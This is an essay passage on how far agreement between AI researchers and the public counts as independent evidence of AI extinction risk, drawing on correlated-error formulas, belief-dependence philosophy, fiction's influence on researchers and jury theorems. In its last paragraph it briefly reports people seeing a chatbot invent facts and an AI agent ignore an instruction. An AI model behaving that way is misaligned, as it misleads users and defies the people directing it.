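Statisticians measure this with the correlation between people's errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one person's mistake says nothing about anyone else's, and 1 if everybody makes the same mistakes. When *n* people have errors with correlation ρ, their average opinion is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

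*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number among 1,000 people | Effective number among 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

Beyond a certain point, asking more people hardly helps, because the effective number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. A poll of 1,000 people still measures public opinion to within about three points, but as evidence about AI, their answers count as about five independent opinions.

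If 1,000 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will almost certainly be right. With only five independent people, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, only slightly better than one person alone.

By the same formula, if the errors of the 2,778 researchers in the AI Impacts survey also had a correlation of 0.2, their opinions would be worth about five independent ones too. Researchers read each other's papers and go to the same conferences, and Goldman thought it extremely common for people in the same intellectual field to be influenced by the same few colleagues.

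Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI extinction, and 0.2 is only an example. To estimate it, researchers would need many similar questions with known answers, so they could see how often people were wrong together. The problem also arises outside AI. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that philosophers had long argued about whether a majority deserves more trust than a minority without estimating how much harm dependence does.

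### When both groups know the same stories

Two groups can also make the same mistake without either copying the other. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines a woman called Dawn who judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements. Millions of other people judge it by the way the chicken walks. Both methods are right 90% of the time. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. The millions never copied each other, but they all used the same method, so an outsider should consider both answers about equally likely.

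If AI researchers and the public both learned from science fiction that intelligent machines turn on their makers, their agreement may not be independent evidence. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard looked for such influence by interviewing twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom. They found that literature affected the researchers' choice of field and research topics, their bonds with colleagues, and how they explained their work, thought about ethics, and imagined the future.

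Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of science fiction influencing AI researchers. One researcher said that Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics. A major British AI research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and the science fiction writer Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Many interviewees mentioned stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. These stories sometimes influenced the researchers, who also had to know them to explain to the public why they were a poor guide to real AI.

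The influence of fiction may be stronger among people who work specifically on AI risk. Harms writes that several people in AI safety have credited his novel *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the danger. He also names three researchers and says Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) was central to their decision to work on reducing the risk. One reader commented that at a 2014 reunion of a group that taught reasoning skills, the question "Are you here because of HPMOR?" divided attendees in half. But Harms himself came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he acknowledges that people already interested in these ideas may also be drawn to such novels.

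Fiction could also make researchers more hopeful. Asimov's robots are mostly helpful, and in Banks's *Culture* novels superintelligent machines look after a society where nobody has to work. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard ran a small pilot study and didn't measure whether researchers who read more science fiction gave higher estimates of extinction. Their study shows that researchers know the same stories as the public, but not that the stories explain the researchers' fear.

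A common cause can weaken the evidence from agreement more than copying does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the same story has persuaded both groups to say the risk is real, whether or not it is. Otherwise the groups judge independently, with experts saying the risk is real 70% of the time if it is and 30% if it isn't, and the public saying so 60% and 40% of the time, as before.

| What an outsider learns | Probability if risk is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
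|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say yes | 85% | 65% | 1.31 |
| Experts and public both say yes | 71% | 56% | 1.27 |
| Experts say yes, public says no | 14% | 9% | 1.56 |

Without the story, the experts' yes would have a ratio of 2.33, and adding the public's yes would raise it to 3.5. If the story may have persuaded everyone, the public's agreement slightly weakens the case because it makes that explanation more likely. The public's disagreement strengthens the case because it shows that the story cannot have persuaded the experts either. The possibility of the story mainly weakens the experts' own testimony, whose ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.31 before the public's answer is considered.

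The assumption that a story completely determines people's answers is extreme, especially when those people are researchers. Szilard got an idea from a novel and then tested it. A researcher who got the idea of a disobedient machine from a film can test whether real systems disobey, and drop the idea if they don't. A story that only suggested the question weakens the evidence much less than one that supplied the answer.

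### Do followers count if they think for themselves?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent opinions often do add evidence. Barnett explains her argument with an example of three students who are equally good at logic and are taking a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite, and Chad copies Beth. It seems obvious that someone who peeks at their papers shouldn't count the answers as two against one.

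Lackey replied that it depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's reasoning, his agreement counts, because someone has double-checked Beth's answer but not Anna's. If he only considered whether Beth was reliable before copying, his agreement still counts for something, because it shows that another person judged her trustworthy. It counts for nothing only if he copied without thinking, but then, Lackey said, he was not really Beth's equal, since an equal would have thought about it.

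David Coady also rejects Goldman's conclusion. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he argues that the principle behind it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

Lackey's argument gives a little support to counting public agreement as independent evidence. Very few people can check the technical arguments for AI extinction, but people do seem to choose whom to believe. In the focus groups of July 2026, liberals found the warnings of Altman, Musk and Amodei fairly convincing and conservatives did not, so people were not just repeating whatever a famous expert said. But their choices are evidence about the experts only if they are good at recognising trustworthy ones. If they choose by politics or fame, a large following shows little about whether an expert is right.

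Barnett defends the traditional view with a different account of dependence. On this account, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty, and the less predictable it was, the more it adds. If the public simply followed AI researchers, the data should show its opinion moving when theirs did.

Between 2022 and 2023, the median researcher's estimate stayed the same on both extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated. On a separate question about the long-run effects of machines better than humans at every task, the average probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. Over roughly the same period, the share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of extinction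 more than doubled.

Nobody could therefore have predicted the public's opinion from that of researchers as a group. But the public may have followed the few researchers who signed letters and gave interviews, in which case its opinion would still depend on theirs. An outsider who had already counted Hinton's warning as evidence should not count it again just because millions of people had heard it.

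### Can a large crowd be right anyway?

Some of the best-known arguments for trusting large groups come from jury theorems. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, trace the original theorem to the French philosopher Condorcet in 1785 and its first proof to the mathematician Laplace in 1812. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

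Both conditions are a problem when the question is AI extinction. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong. It is hard to know whether members of the public are more likely to be right or wrong about a question that depends on machines that do not yet exist.

In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence. Which kind applies depends on the network of causes behind people's opinions, including evidence that everyone has seen. People who never speak to each other can still have dependent opinions because they read the same newspaper.

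A group can still do better than its members when they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the news about AI points towards the truth 80% of the time, and each person interprets it correctly 70% of the time. A single person is right 62% of the time, either by interpreting good evidence correctly or by misreading bad evidence (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). In a very large group, individual misreadings cancel out, so the majority follows the news and is right 80% of the time. Adding more people can't raise that above 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a line of research in which large groups stay fallible like this, contrary to Condorcet's conclusion.

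So a majority of the public can be more likely to be right than a typical member of the public, and still provide no further evidence to someone who has already read the news its members rely on.

### Were the early polls independent?

Polls from before 2023 are the best case for treating public worry as separate evidence, because they predate the open letters. Researchers' concern also predates the letters. In 2022, half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more.

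But experts were debating the subject before the first extinction poll. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom ran it because some people worried that superintelligence could arrive within decades and bring great risks, while others ignored such ideas or considered them science fiction. The people who answered the early extinction polls were independent of the experts who signed the 2023 letters, but not necessarily of the earlier experts whose ideas those signatories had also absorbed.

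A more serious problem is that the early respondents had little to go on. Many of the people Monmouth polled in 2015 had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". They may have been independent of experts, but they had no way to tell whether AI was dangerous. They were about equally likely to say they were worried whether the danger was real or not, so in Goldman's terms their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

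People who have used AI tools since then may have seen a chatbot invent facts or an AI agent ignore an instruction, which gives them a small piece of evidence that doesn't depend on any expert or film. These failures are only weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction, and the same people may have found the tools harmless many other times. A pollster could find out how much of the public's worry rests on such experience by asking worried people what they have seen an AI system do.
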